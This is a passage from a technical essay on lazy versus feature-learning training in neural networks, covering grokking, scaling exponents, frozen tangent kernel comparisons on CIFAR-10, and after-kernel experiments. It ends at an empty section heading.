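In another experiment, 15% of the training images had wrong labels. At first, both copies learned only the correctly labelled images, and their loss on the mislabelled ones rose. The lazy copy started to memorize wrong labels when its loss on the correctly labelled images had fallen to about 1.5, while the normal copy started at about 1.25. The normal copy also reached a lower test loss, so stopping its training at the right time would give a better classifier.

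George and colleagues found the same priority when the easy examples were those whose labels correlated with a spurious feature, one that happens to predict the label in the training data. This bias can then make a network rely on that feature, as happened when Nam and colleagues wrote the labels into the corners of MNIST images.

### Grokking as delayed feature learning

Late feature learning may also explain grokking, the long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) describe it as a shift from lazy training to feature learning. The network first fits the training data with its initial features, which suit the task badly. The features keep changing, and the test error falls once they align with the target.

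The paper's main example is a two-layer network that learns the quadratic target ½(β·x)² from D-dimensional inputs. Its activation function is h + (ε/2)h², and its output weights are fixed. A lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn this target, and more if ε is small, while a network that learns features can do so with far fewer. Between these two sample sizes, the network can fit the training labels long before it generalizes.

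The test error rises at first because the network fits the training labels with its strong linear features, although the target has no linear part. Early in training, the network therefore behaves much like a poor linear function of the inputs. Later, the hidden weights turn towards β, the network's linear part shrinks and the test error falls.

If this account is right, changing the output scale α or how well the initial kernel fits the task should change the delay. Kumar and colleagues found that a larger α lengthened the delay and a small α removed it. When α was very large, the network stayed close to its linearization and its final test error was high. Reducing ε, which makes the initial kernel worse for this task, also lengthened the delay but lowered the final error, because the network had to learn better features.

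They also produced grokking on random Gaussian inputs by using an eigenvector of the initial kernel table as the labels. The network generalized immediately with the leading eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and did not generalize at all with the 100th. Generalization was thus delayed when the initial features were poor but there was still enough data to learn better ones.

Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay and a falling weight norm. As a counterexample, Kumar and colleagues trained a network with 100 hidden units on addition modulo 23, using plain gradient descent without weight decay. It grokked while its weight norm increased. On MNIST, where large starting weights were already known to cause grokking, they removed the delay by lowering α without changing the starting weights. In their view, large starting weights cause grokking by making training lazy.

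Weight decay can still affect the timing. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes training as a fast phase that approaches the lazy solution, then a slow drift towards the rich solution through weights that all fit the training data perfectly. It notes that weight decay can trigger or speed up this transition. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) considers the causal role of the weight norm unclear. If the lazy start causes the delay, starting in the rich regime should avoid it. *Position* recommends doing this by using smaller initial weights or enlarging the targets.

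With classification losses, the length of training can determine which bias a network has. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) finds that diagonal linear networks reach the rich bias if they are trained for long enough, however large their starting weights. A classifier that looks lazy when training stops might therefore have learned a different function with more training.

### What the transformer tests qualify

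Kumar and colleagues also changed the amount of grokking in a one-layer transformer on modular addition by varying α. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) questions whether such an experiment isolates the effect of laziness.

The difficulty is the learning rate. With squared error and plain gradient descent, dividing the learning rate by α² keeps training comparable across output scales. But the transformer uses cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. AdamW divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which largely cancels the effect of α. Dividing the learning rate by α² therefore changes the actual step size and the strength of weight decay, which common software multiplies by the learning rate. With α = 0.1, both become 100 times larger.

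Singh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. When they divided the learning rate by α², a larger α delayed generalization, as the lazy account predicts, but the sizes of the parameter updates differed greatly between values of α. When they kept the learning rate at 0.001, the early updates were similar in size, and a larger α sped up generalization instead. They attribute this to α sharpening the probabilities that the transformer computes from its outputs.

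They also tracked the activations just before the output layer on the training examples. The effective number of dimensions and the spectrum of these activations changed continuously, even while the transformer was memorizing its training data. A lazy first phase would have left them almost fixed. Generalization coincided with the features becoming more compressible.

The placement of layer normalization, which standardizes the scale of activations, also affected the delay. Normalizing the inputs to the feed-forward block gave the fastest generalization. When only the inputs that determine the attention weights were normalized, the transformer did not generalize within 10,000 passes through the data. Without normalization, the feed-forward block relied heavily on the scale of its inputs while it memorized the training data, and less once the transformer generalized.

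These tests cover small transformers trained on a single task with an adaptive optimizer, and Singh and colleagues caution that the results may not apply elsewhere. The results don't undermine the explanation for the polynomial task, where Kumar and colleagues used plain gradient descent and could follow the features directly. For transformers, the tests show that a delay between fitting and generalizing is not enough to conclude that training began in the lazy regime.

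### When feature learning improves the scaling exponent

Feature learning can lower the error at a given amount of training without changing the exponent that sets how quickly the error falls as training continues. In their 2024 work on scaling laws, Bordelon and colleagues ask when it also changes this exponent. They study a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the eigenfunctions of an infinite-width tangent kernel. These eigenfunctions can be nonlinear in the raw inputs, and the network learns by reweighting them. Every training step uses fresh examples, so the number of steps t also measures the amount of data.

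The result depends on an exponent q that describes how well the initial kernel suits the task. If the network is lazy and large enough, its test loss falls as t^(−q). A task is easy if q is greater than 1, in which case the target has a finite norm in the initial kernel. It is hard if q is less than 1, in which case the norm is infinite. For easy tasks, feature learning leaves the exponent at q, although it can lower the loss by a constant factor. For hard tasks, it raises the exponent to

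χ = 2q/(1 + q).

If q = 0.5, the exponent rises from 0.5 to about 0.67, so cutting the loss tenfold takes about 32 times as many steps, compared with 100 times for the lazy network. For very hard tasks, where q is close to zero, the exponent nearly doubles.

The improvement comes from a kernel that keeps growing. A target with infinite norm requires ever larger weights, and the kernel grows with them, as t^(1−χ). By step t, the network has learned as much as a frozen kernel would in about t^(2−χ) steps, so its loss is about t^(−q(2−χ)). Since the loss is also t^(−χ) by definition, χ = q(2 − χ), which gives the formula. On an easy task, the kernel settles at a finite size, so the network learns faster only by a constant factor.

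The exponent for model size does not change, because in this theory a network with N features can learn at most the top N components of the target, however it reweights them. The benefit for total compute (model size times the number of steps) is therefore smaller. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall as k^(−2) and q = 0.5, the best exponent for compute rises from 0.33 to 0.40.

Bordelon and colleagues tested the theory on four-layer networks learning functions on a circle, where they could set q through the target or the activation function. The predicted exponents matched the measured ones for both easy and hard tasks, and also for a convolutional network on an enlarged version of MNIST. On CIFAR-5M, an enlarged version of CIFAR-10, the loss of a residual network first followed the prediction but later fell faster, possibly because the theory allows only new combinations of the initial features,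 while a real network may learn features outside their span.

The theory also predicts that an architecture with a better exponent than another in the lazy regime will keep that advantage on hard tasks after feature learning. The initial kernel would then still be useful for comparing architectures, even where it underestimates how fast they improve. Bordelon and colleagues say this prediction needs much more testing.

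## Do practical networks beat their own frozen kernels?

We can measure what moving features contribute by comparing a trained network with regression on its initial tangent kernel. The two versions of this comparison can lead to opposite conclusions. One uses the infinite-width kernel, which is not random. The other linearizes the finite network around its starting weights, so it keeps the random errors of a finite kernel. Both frozen models are linear in the parameters and nonlinear in the inputs.

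Most of the direct comparisons date from 2019 to 2021 and used small networks on CIFAR-10, so they are not evidence about current large models. Since then, researchers have mostly debated how to interpret them.

### The first exact convolutional kernels

In *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) gave the first efficient exact algorithm for the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide convolutional network. They compared these kernels with 1,024-channel networks trained on CIFAR-10 by stochastic gradient descent with squared loss. To keep the comparison fair, they used no data augmentation, batch normalization or weight decay. Half of the networks used global average pooling, which averages each channel over all image positions before the output layer. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

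| Layers | Network | Kernel | Network with pooling | Kernel with pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel reached 77.4%, about ten points above the best earlier result for a fixed Gaussian process kernel. The best networks were still five to six points ahead, and Arora and colleagues concluded that theories of the lazy regime probably can't fully explain the success of neural networks. But the kernel won four of the ten comparisons, all at small depths. It won one of these partly because the three-layer network without pooling never fully fitted its training images. Without pooling, the network kept improving with depth, while the kernel did best with six layers.

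In the same work, replacing the exact infinite-width kernel with the gradients of a random finite network could lower accuracy by about five points on the task of telling planes from cars. The choice of frozen kernel therefore matters, because a network can be more accurate than its own linearization but less accurate than the infinite-width kernel.

Whether a network beats a kernel also depends on the amount of training data. *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (2019) compared convolutional kernels with ResNet-34, a 34-layer residual network, on small random subsets of CIFAR-10. With 320 training images, the best kernel reached 36.6% accuracy and the network 33.2%. With 640 images, the difference was one percentage point, about the size of the variation between runs, and with 1,280 the network could outperform the kernel.

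### Separating features from randomness

A single finite network can be less accurate than an infinite-width kernel merely because its predictions depend on its random starting weights. In *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020) measured this effect by averaging the outputs of 64 networks with different starting weights. They used fully connected networks with three layers of 2,048 units and convolutional networks with eight layers of 512 channels. In the basic setting, they trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with squared loss and a small constant learning rate, and solved the kernel regression exactly. These are the test accuracies, in percent, for networks with NTK scaling.

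| Architecture | One network | Linearized network | Average of 64 networks | Infinite-width kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2 | 48.6 | 58.1 | 58.3 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 60.7 | 55.8 | 71.3 | 66.8 |
| Convolutional, pooling | 80.6 | about 70 | 85.2 | 77.0 |

For the fully connected network, averaging closed almost all of the 12-point gap. An average of linearized networks did equally well, at 58.0%. The single network therefore did worse because of randomness, and at this width and learning rate it learned roughly what its frozen kernel would have learned.

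The convolutional networks did gain something from changing their features. Without pooling, the average of 64 networks scored 4.5 points higher than the kernel, although a single network scored 6 points lower. With pooling, even a single network outperformed the kernel. The figure for the linearized network with pooling is less informative, because that network had not fitted its training images after more than 10 million steps. Lee and colleagues attribute this to pooling, which makes the kernel's eigenvalues much more unequal and slows training by a factor of about 1,000.

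Changes to the training procedure could put a network ahead of its kernel. Weight decay and early stopping together raised the convolutional network without pooling from 60.7% to 75.9%, well above its kernel. No combination of weight decay, early stopping and a larger learning rate made a single fully connected network match its kernel. When data augmentation was added, the fully connected network reached 69.4% and the tangent kernel 61.5%. This comparison favours the network, because the kernel could use augmentation only in a limited form, by averaging 50 predictors fitted to separately augmented copies of the data.

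Better preprocessing also narrowed the gap without feature learning. Partially equalizing the variance across input directions raised the pooled kernel from 77.0% to 83.2%, while the network with the same preprocessing reached 83.8%. So a network's lead over one frozen kernel doesn't measure its lead over the best fixed features.

Few experiments have extended these comparisons to larger images, partly because the kernels require so much computation. Lee and colleagues used about 1,200 GPU-hours to compute the pooled kernel for CIFAR-10. According to Arora and colleagues, the computation grows with the square of the number of images and the square of the number of pixels. At that rate, computing the kernel for the standard ImageNet training set, with 1.28 million images of 224 by 224 pixels, would take more than a billion GPU-hours.

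### Why the architecture changes the sign

On images, lazy training often outperforms feature learning in fully connected networks, while the reverse is often true in convolutional ones. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (Petrini, 2023) explains the difference through invariances, which are changes to an input that leave its label the same.

A fully connected network can learn a linear invariance by ignoring input directions that don't matter, as the rich networks of Brandon and colleagues did with the cosines of the angles. The label of a photograph also stays the same when we slightly shift, stretch or bend the image, but a network can't become insensitive to these deformations by ignoring a fixed set of directions. Petrini found that training makes fully connected networks less invariant to smooth deformations. They can then overfit, and a kernel method that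 learns no features may do better. Convolutional networks do learn this invariance, and the more invariant ones tend to be more accurate.

Selecting features can do harm by making a network more sensitive to small shifts in the image. Shifting an image by one pixel can completely change the input to a hidden unit that reads a single informative pixel, but it replaces only one of the ten values if the unit averages ten neighbouring pixels in a row. A frozen kernel favours broad areas of light and dark, which small deformations hardly change. A fully connected network that learns features may lose this smoothness because it concentrates on fewer directions.

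Weight sharing may be another reason convolutional networks do better outside the lazy regime. Without pooling, weight sharing doesn't change the infinite-width kernel. Lee and colleagues tested its effect in trained networks by shifting the test images. A wide convolutional network without pooling lost accuracy as quickly as a fully connected one, while a narrower network trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly. They conjecture that, without pooling, a network can exploit weight sharing only when it is far from the kernel regime.

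### The same images with different labels

Whether a network outperforms its frozen kernel also depends on the task. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) kept the CIFAR-10 images but replaced their labels. They trained several architectures and their linearized versions by stochastic gradient descent for 100 passes through the data.

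In one set of tasks, the label of an image was the sign of an eigenfunction of the network's initial tangent kernel. As the eigenvalue decreased, both the networks and their linearized versions became less accurate, and a ResNet18 took longer to fit the labels and moved further from its starting weights. The linearized networks were much more accurate than the ordinary ones. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues attribute the ordinary networks' disadvantage to how their kernels change during training. The kernel rotates mostly along a single axis, which helps the network fit the training labels quickly but can hurt its accuracy on new images.

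In another set, the label was the sign of v·x for some direction v, so the target was linear in the inputs. Convolutional networks learn such targets much more easily in some directions than in others. For Gaussian inputs, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues prove that the alignment of the function v·x with the initial kernel is ‖Mv‖², where M is the average derivative of the output with respect to both the weights and the inputs. They used M to rank the directions, and the trained networks were more accurate on targets whose directions ranked higher.

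This time the ordinary networks beat their linearizations by a wide margin, so models nonlinear in their parameters were better at learning functions that are linear in the inputs. The initial kernel can accurately predict which of two tasks is harder for a network, even when it poorly predicts the network's performance on either.

### Is a weak optimizer to blame?

In *Infinite Width Models That Work*, Sernau (2024) argues that the absence of feature learning can't fully explain why infinite-width models do worse. An infinitely wide hidden layer already contains units with every possible setting of the hidden weights. Instead of turning more units towards a useful direction, training can give larger output weights to the units that already point that way. Sernau proves that a change in output weights can reproduce the effect of any small movement of the hidden weights.

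This shows that frozen features can express the same functions, but not that training will produce the same function from limited data. Ghorbani and colleagues proved that a fixed rotation-invariant kernel needs on the order of d³ examples to learn a cubic function of a single direction, even though infinitely many random features can express that cubic.

Sernau's alternative explanation is that the usual kernel limit models plain gradient descent, while practitioners train their best models with optimizers such as Adam. Sernau modifies Adam to obtain an infinite-width limit, averaging the squared gradients over all hidden units so that every unit has the same step size for a given output. The resulting predictor is still a weighted sum of the kernel functions K(x, xⱼ), with different coefficients, so the lower bound on the number of examples still applies when the kernel is rotation-invariant.

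The experiment used a six-layer transformer trained on C4, a large collection of web text, for 40,000 steps. Sernau replaced its feed-forward blocks with several alternatives:

- an ordinary block of the same size with its first weight matrix frozen;
- a finite kernel version trained with the usual gradient descent rule;
- the same kernel version with the modified Adam rule.

The usual kernel version did worse than the frozen block, although neither could learn features in its hidden layer. The modified rule removed this difference over a wide range of widths, which is good evidence that a weak optimizer can make a kernel model look worse than it is. But Sernau left open whether the kernel version matches an ordinary feed-forward block that learns its features. That comparison would decide whether feature learning matters.

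The optimizer also can't explain the image results. Lee and colleagues solved the kernel regression exactly and trained the networks with plain stochastic gradient descent at a small learning rate. The pooled convolutional networks still outperformed kernel regression.

### Features that move inside the lazy regime

In *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) question whether a lazy network's features are static. They point out that each hidden unit may change very little while the hidden layer as a whole changes by an amount that doesn't vanish.

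We can see how from the training equation. Suppose the last hidden layer has m units with output weights aᵢ of size about 1, and the layers below are infinitely wide. During lazy training, the input to unit i changes by

(aᵢ/√m) c(x),

where the function c(x) is the same for every unit. It depends on the training errors and on the tangent kernel of the layers below. With 10,000 units and c(x) = 1, each unit's input changes by only about 0.01, but the combined change has length 1, just as the small movements of individual weights add up in a wide network.

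St-Arnaud and colleagues also prove that the inner product of the hidden features at two inputs keeps changing during training, even as m grows. But in the standard limit it starts at order m and changes only by order 1, which for 10,000 units is a relative change of about one part in 10,000. The conjugate kernel, divided by the width as usual, therefore stays constant in the limit.

All the units also change in proportion to the same c(x), the part of the learned function that comes from training the lower layers. The changes in the features reflect what the network has learned about its current task, but they don't provide a varied set of new features for other tasks. In this sense, both descriptions of the lazy regime are correct. They differ in whether "feature" means the raw activations or the kernel that a later predictor would use.

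St-Arnaud and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on part of text8, a dataset of English text. When they increased the width from 10,000 to 30,000, the average length of the change in the last hidden layer rose from 4.9 to 10.6. The largest change in any single unit also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138, though under lazy scaling it should have fallen by about 40%. These networks don't seem to have followed the infinite-width limit, so we can learn little about that limit from these measurements.

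St-Arnaud and colleagues also object to Yang and Hu's Word2Vec test, in which lazy word vectors looked random. That test used a single hidden layer, where the features of different words start out independent. With two hidden layers and ReLU units, they start out correlated. But if each word has its own input coordinate, the infinite-width formula gives every pair of different words the same correlation, 1/π (about 0.32), so the initial features still contain no information about which words are similar.

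### Random sampling and transfer learning

Chris Mingard argues instead that feature learning happens but isn't the source of a network's useful bias. One could draw all the weights at random, again and again, until a network happens to fit the training data. If networks found this way generalize like trained ones, the bias must come from how often random weights produce each function, and gradient descent adds little.

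On this view, learned features matter because they let a network be compact. A narrow network can't express a complicated function with random hidden weights, so it has to learn its features, while a very wide one already has enough random features. ImageNet inputs of 256 by 256 pixels contain about 200,000 numbers, and the layers of a ResNet18 are at least a hundred times narrower. A ResNet18 would therefore need to learn features even if they didn't improve its inductive bias.

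We can check part of this argument at infinite width, where random sampling amounts to Bayesian regression with the conjugate kernel. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the conjugate kernel usually did slightly better than the tangent kernel. For the fully connected architecture it reached 58.6% accuracy, about the same as the average of 64 trained networks. For the pooled convolutional architecture it reached 78.0%, compared with 80.6% for a single trained network and 85.2% for the average. Random sampling at infinite width therefore accounts for the fully connected result but only part of the convolutional one.

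A bias towards simple functions involves two separate claims, that the functions random weights produce most often are simple and that random weights produce every simple function fairly often. Proofs about random sampling support only the first. For example, the cubic x₁³ − 3x₁ is simple to write down, but an infinitely wide fully connected network has no bias towards it over the same cubic in any other direction.

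*Why bigger is not always better* (Aitchison, 2019) notes that infinite Bayesian networks can't learn representations because their kernel is fixed in advance. In finite Bayesian networks, the kernel can adapt to the data, which helps when the initial kernel suits the task badly. Random sampling is therefore compatible with feature learning at finite width, and poor results for infinite networks don't refute Mingard's argument about finite ones.

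The main reply to these arguments concerns transfer learning, in which a network trained on one task learns a related task from fewer examples. With a frozen tangent kernel, training on the first task changes only the function from which the second task starts. Suppose two inputs each have a kernel value of 1 with themselves and 0.5 with each other, and pretraining has taught the network to output 1 on both. We then give it one new label, y, for the first input. Its prediction for the second input becomes

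1 + 0.5(y − 1).

If the new task is the same as the old one, y is 1 and the prediction is correct, whereas a network starting from zero would predict only 0.5. If the new task reverses both labels, y is −1 and the prediction is 0. A network starting from zero would predict −0.5, which is closer to the correct −1, so pretraining has made the result worse. If pretraining had instead changed the features and raised the kernel value between the two inputs to 0.9, the prediction would be 1 + 0.9 × (−2) = −0.8. The features would then encode that the two inputs share a label, which helps whichever label it is.

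A Bayesian model with a fixed kernel can also carry information forward by using its posterior from the first dataset as the prior for the second. But this is equivalent to fitting a single function to both datasets, so it helps when the second dataset contains more examples of the same task, and not when a new task uses the same features in a different way.

In the discussion of *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a 2022 forum post, one participant argues that a theory of generalization needn't mention feature learning, since Bayesian updating only reweights fixed hypotheses, and finite networks might just have a slightly better prior than the tangent kernel. Another answers that pretraining on a related task helps only if features change, and that it would be a strange coincidence if those changes were useless on a single task. The success of pretraining is strong evidence that practical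 networks move away from their initial kernels. The coincidence argument is weaker, because fully connected networks trained on images can change their features without becoming more accurate on the task at hand.

### "Almost linear" in which sense?

*DL models are secretly linear* (2023), a forum proposal, suggests that the internal representations of neural networks are almost completely linear, which seems at first to support a lazy account of deep learning. If the proposal is right, researchers who found the direction for a concept could amplify it, remove it or mix it with others, and might build a lie detector by measuring such directions while a model runs. The forum version, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, is labelled "pretty speculative".

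The proposal is about directions in activation space. The discussion around it also brought in the theory of wide networks, but that theory is about linearity in the parameters, so evidence for either one is not evidence for the other.

Linearity in the inputs is a separate question, which experimenters can test by removing a network's nonlinear units. Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff did this for image classification and machine translation in *Nonlinear Advantage* (2023), using a penalty that made some channels fully linear. Removing nonlinearity early in training reduced performance much more than removing it late. A trained network may thus need fewer nonlinear units than it did while learning, so its simplicity at the end doesn't imply that its training was lazy.

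Linear directions in a network's activations don't show whether training was lazy either. Any network with a linear output layer computes its answer by projecting the last hidden layer onto one direction, however it was trained. If a hidden unit has learned to compute the product x₁x₂, that product lies along a single direction in activation space, even though it is not a linear function of the inputs and the unit's weights may have moved far from their initial values to produce it.

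## Kernels taken from trained networks

When a trained network outperforms its initial kernel, the comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from learned features. To find out, we can stop training, compute the empirical tangent kernel from the current weights, and fit a new model with that kernel. Like a lazy network, the new model is linear in its parameters and nonlinear in its inputs, but training has shaped its features.

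### The after-kernel test

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output on input x, where θ is the weights when training stops. The features of x are the gradient ∇f(x; θ) with respect to the weights, and their inner products give the kernel that Long (2021) named the after kernel in *Properties of the After Kernel*. We discard the network's own output and fit a linear predictor b·∇f(x; θ) to labelled examples, starting from b = 0. Its error on new inputs measures how useful the features' inductive bias is.

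Linearizing a network around its final weights θ doesn't test whether its gradients are useful features, because the linearization includes the trained function f(x; θ) as its starting point. It matches the network before being fitted to any labels, even if the gradients are useless as features. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, leave this term out for that reason, so the new model has to recover the function from labels.

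In many networks the slopes can at least express the trained function. If a ReLU network has L layers and no bias terms, multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L. Differentiating with respect to c at c = 1 gives

∇f(x; θ)·θ = L f(x; θ),

so the coefficients b = θ/L reproduce the network exactly. What remains to be tested is whether a fit that prefers small coefficients will choose this function, or an equally accurate one, from a limited number of examples.

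The result also depends on which examples we use for the new fit. If we reuse the network's training examples, their labels enter twice, once through the kernel and once through the fit. Suppose the network has memorized a cat mislabelled as a dog. Its slopes have already changed to separate this image from other cats, so the new model can easily repeat the mistake. The two models then agree partly because both have memorized the same labels. With fresh examples, we test whether the features help with labels that did not shape them. But fresh labels are also extra information, and we have to count them to make a fair comparison.

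### When the new fit should match the network

With weight decay, the match can be exact. Suppose we minimize

½ Σ (f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)² + (λ/2)‖θ‖²

until the gradient is zero. At that point

λθ = Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) ∇f(xⱼ; θ).

Taking the inner product of both sides with ∇f(x; θ) and using the identity above gives

λL f(x) = Σ (yⱼ − f(xⱼ)) K(x, xⱼ),

where K is the after-kernel. Solving for the outputs on the training examples, we get

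f(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λL·I)⁻¹y.

This is kernel ridge regression with penalty λL. The trained network is therefore a kernel predictor, although we could not have written down its kernel before training.

In *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derive such kernels for infinitely wide networks that learn features. They also trained a two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units on 300 images from two classes of CIFAR-10. With weight decay, the after-kernel closely reproduced the network's predictions on test images. Without weight decay, the network was not a kernel predictor, and its function depended on the kernels it had throughout training, which may have differed from the after-kernel. In the special case of silent alignment, these kernels differ only in scale, but Lauditi and colleagues note that no complete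 theory explains when the after-kernel and the final function correspond.

A trained network and regression with its after-kernel often agree closely, even without weight decay. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained three-layer ReLU networks on polynomials of a single input direction. They varied the output scale, the number of examples n, and the width N from 177 to 1,000. Regression with the after-kernel had almost the same test error as the network in all these settings, both lazy and rich.

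They used this agreement to work out when a network's random starting weights begin to limit its accuracy. On these targets, the error of the infinite-width kernel falls as 1/n², where n is the number of training examples, while the variance of a finite network's kernel is of order 1/N, where N is the width. The two are equal when n is about √N, so quadrupling the width only doubles the number of examples at which the variance begins to limit accuracy. Stronger feature learning increased that number.

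### The kernel improves before the network does

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the kernel of a 20-layer residual network during training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared the kernel at different points in training using a distance that ignores changes in overall scale. The kernel changed quickly in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), then slowly and at a roughly constant rate. The same happened when they held the learning rate constant, so the usual cuts in the learning rate don't explain the slowdown.

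They also copied networks at different points in training and continued training each copy with the data in a different random order. When they made the copies at the start, the error rose along the straight line between the copies' final weights. This rise almost disappeared for copies made after two or three epochs, about when the kernel started changing more slowly.

To measure the kernel's quality, Fort and colleagues trained the network normally up to some epoch, then switched to training its linearization around the weights at that point. Switching after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearized training from the initial weights. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs gave about the same error as all 200 epochs of normal training.

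This differs from the after-kernel test because the linearized model starts with everything the network has already learned. A later switch means it starts with more, so the match at 30 to 90 epochs is weaker evidence about the kernel than the early gain. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linearized training at the point of lowest test error, which favours the linearized model.

In another comparison, normal training continued after the switch, but at a very low learning rate. It did better than linearized training only when the switch came in the first few epochs. After those epochs, a network trained at a very low rate behaved almost linearly in its parameters around its weights at the switch, though it did not at ordinary learning rates.

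Long discarded the network's function and fitted a new classifier. The tasks were to tell 3s from 8s and 5s from 6s on MNIST, and cats from dogs on CIFAR-10. One network was a small convolutional network similar to VGG and another had four fully connected hidden layers, each with about 100,000 parameters. A larger convolutional network had about a million. The new classifier was a hard-margin support vector machine, which finds the shortest coefficient vector b that satisfies

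yⱼ b·∇f(xⱼ; θ) ≥ 1

for every training example, with labels of 1 and −1. Long chose it because, under certain conditions, theory predicts that a network trained to convergence becomes equivalent to this classifier on its own after-kernel.

For the fully connected network on MNIST and the convolutional network on cats and dogs, the after-kernel gave much lower test error than the initial kernel, and most of the gain came within a few epochs. The convolutional network's initial kernel was already good on MNIST, so training improved it little. For much of training, the classifier using the after-kernel was much more accurate than the network itself, though the network eventually matched its accuracy. Long's interpretation is that the network spends much of its training fitting a linear model over features that it largely settled much earlier.

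Long fitted the new classifier to the same examples that had trained the network, so the result separates useful features from memorized labels less cleanly than a fit on fresh examples would. The lower test error still shows that the features had improved for new images.

Fitting the coefficients also affects a kernel's accuracy. *TorchNTK* (2022), which describes a software library for computing these kernels, includes a small experiment that weights every training example equally instead of fitting the coefficients. The final kernel was more accurate than the initial one but less accurate than the network, which reached 97.83%.

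### What the new features respond to

Long also measured how much an image's features change when the image is altered, using the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors before and after. A cosine of 1 means the direction of the features did not change. The alterations were a one-pixel shift, a rotation of about 14 degrees and a slight zoom, none of which should change the label.

The features became much less sensitive to these alterations after one epoch, then slowly became more sensitive again. In most cases they ended up less sensitive than at initialization, but the features of the convolutional network trained on cats and dogs ended up much more sensitive to rotation. Training on randomly shifted and rotated images improved test accuracy but generally did not make the features less sensitive, so better accuracy need not come from a more invariant kernel.

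Another test swapped the top left quarter of an image with the bottom right, which preserves most local details but disrupts the overall arrangement. Training made the convolutional networks' features more sensitive to the swap, especially for images of cats and dogs, so they depended more on the image as a whole. In the fully connected network, sensitivity dropped sharply after one epoch and then partly recovered.

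Long then trained networks at several learning rates until each reached the same low training loss. Higher rates gave kernels with lower test error and features that depended more on the whole image. The effect on sensitivity to small shifts, rotations and zooms is unclear, because the paper's abstract reports that higher rates reduced it, while the results section reports that they increased it.

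In most cases, a classifier fitted on the last hidden layer's activations alone was nearly as accurate as one using the full after-kernel. The main exception was the convolutional network on 5s and 6s, where the full after-kernel did substantially better.

### More data for the network, or more data for the kernel

More data can change whether a network or a kernel performs better, so Vyas and colleagues compared data-scaling exponents. Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5M, whose images come from a generative model. They used a convolutional network with squared loss, NTK scaling and 64 channels in its first layer. They trained the network, its linearization at initialization and the infinite-width kernel with the same learning rate and momentum, so that all three would coincide if the network were wide enough.

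They fitted test error with the formula

error = A(1/n + c)^β,

where n is the number of examples, β is the exponent and the constant c allows the error to level off. If c is negligible, halving the error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data. The last two rows of the table are for after-kernels, which Vyas and colleagues kept fixed while varying the number of examples in the new fit.

| Model | Exponent | Data needed to halve the error |
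|---|---|---|
| Empirical kernel at initialization | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| After-kernel from 16,000 examples | 0.103 | 840 times |
| After-kernel from 64,000 examples | 0.097 | 1,270 times |

The network's error fell from 15.0% with 500 examples to 4.1% with 64,000, a factor of 3.7. A pure power law with exponent 0.307 would give a factor of 4.4, so the levelling off is already noticeable in this range.

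The after-kernels have the lowest exponents in the table, but they had lower error than the initial kernel, and the one from 64,000 examples had lower error than the one from 16,000. An exponent measures how quickly error falls, regardless of where it starts. An after-kernel's error starts low because its strongest eigenfunctions match most of the target, and a few hundred examples are enough to fit them. The remaining error lies along weak eigenfunctions, which a fixed kernel learns slowly.

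An after-kernel can have lower error than the initial kernel even if its error falls more slowly as examples are added. For example, if the initial kernel has 30% error with 500 examples and an exponent of 0.185, and the after-kernel has 6% error with 500 examples and an exponent of 0.1, their errors with 64,000 examples would be about 12% and 3.7%. The errors would not be equal until both kernels had about 80 billion examples.

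The network improves faster than any of these fixed kernels because more data also gives it a better kernel. When Vyas and colleagues took the after-kernel of a network trained on n examples and refitted it on n examples, the kernel's error closely tracked the network's at every n. This held whether they reused the training examples or drew fresh ones, so memorized labels do not explain the match. When they refitted the kernel on 500 examples but increased the network's training data from 500 to 1,024,000 examples, the kernel's error kept falling across the whole range.

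A single after-kernel, the kernel taken from a network after training, can explain the network's error at one dataset size, but not how the error falls with more data. A theory of the exponent that describes this fall has to include how the kernel improves. The theory by Bordelon and colleagues does this for hard tasks, where a growing kernel raises the exponent.

Adding the second-order term of the Taylor expansion at the initial weights still gave a model that scaled worse than the network. This is evidence against theories that let the kernel change but hold the higher-order terms fixed.

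### How far the difference in exponents extends

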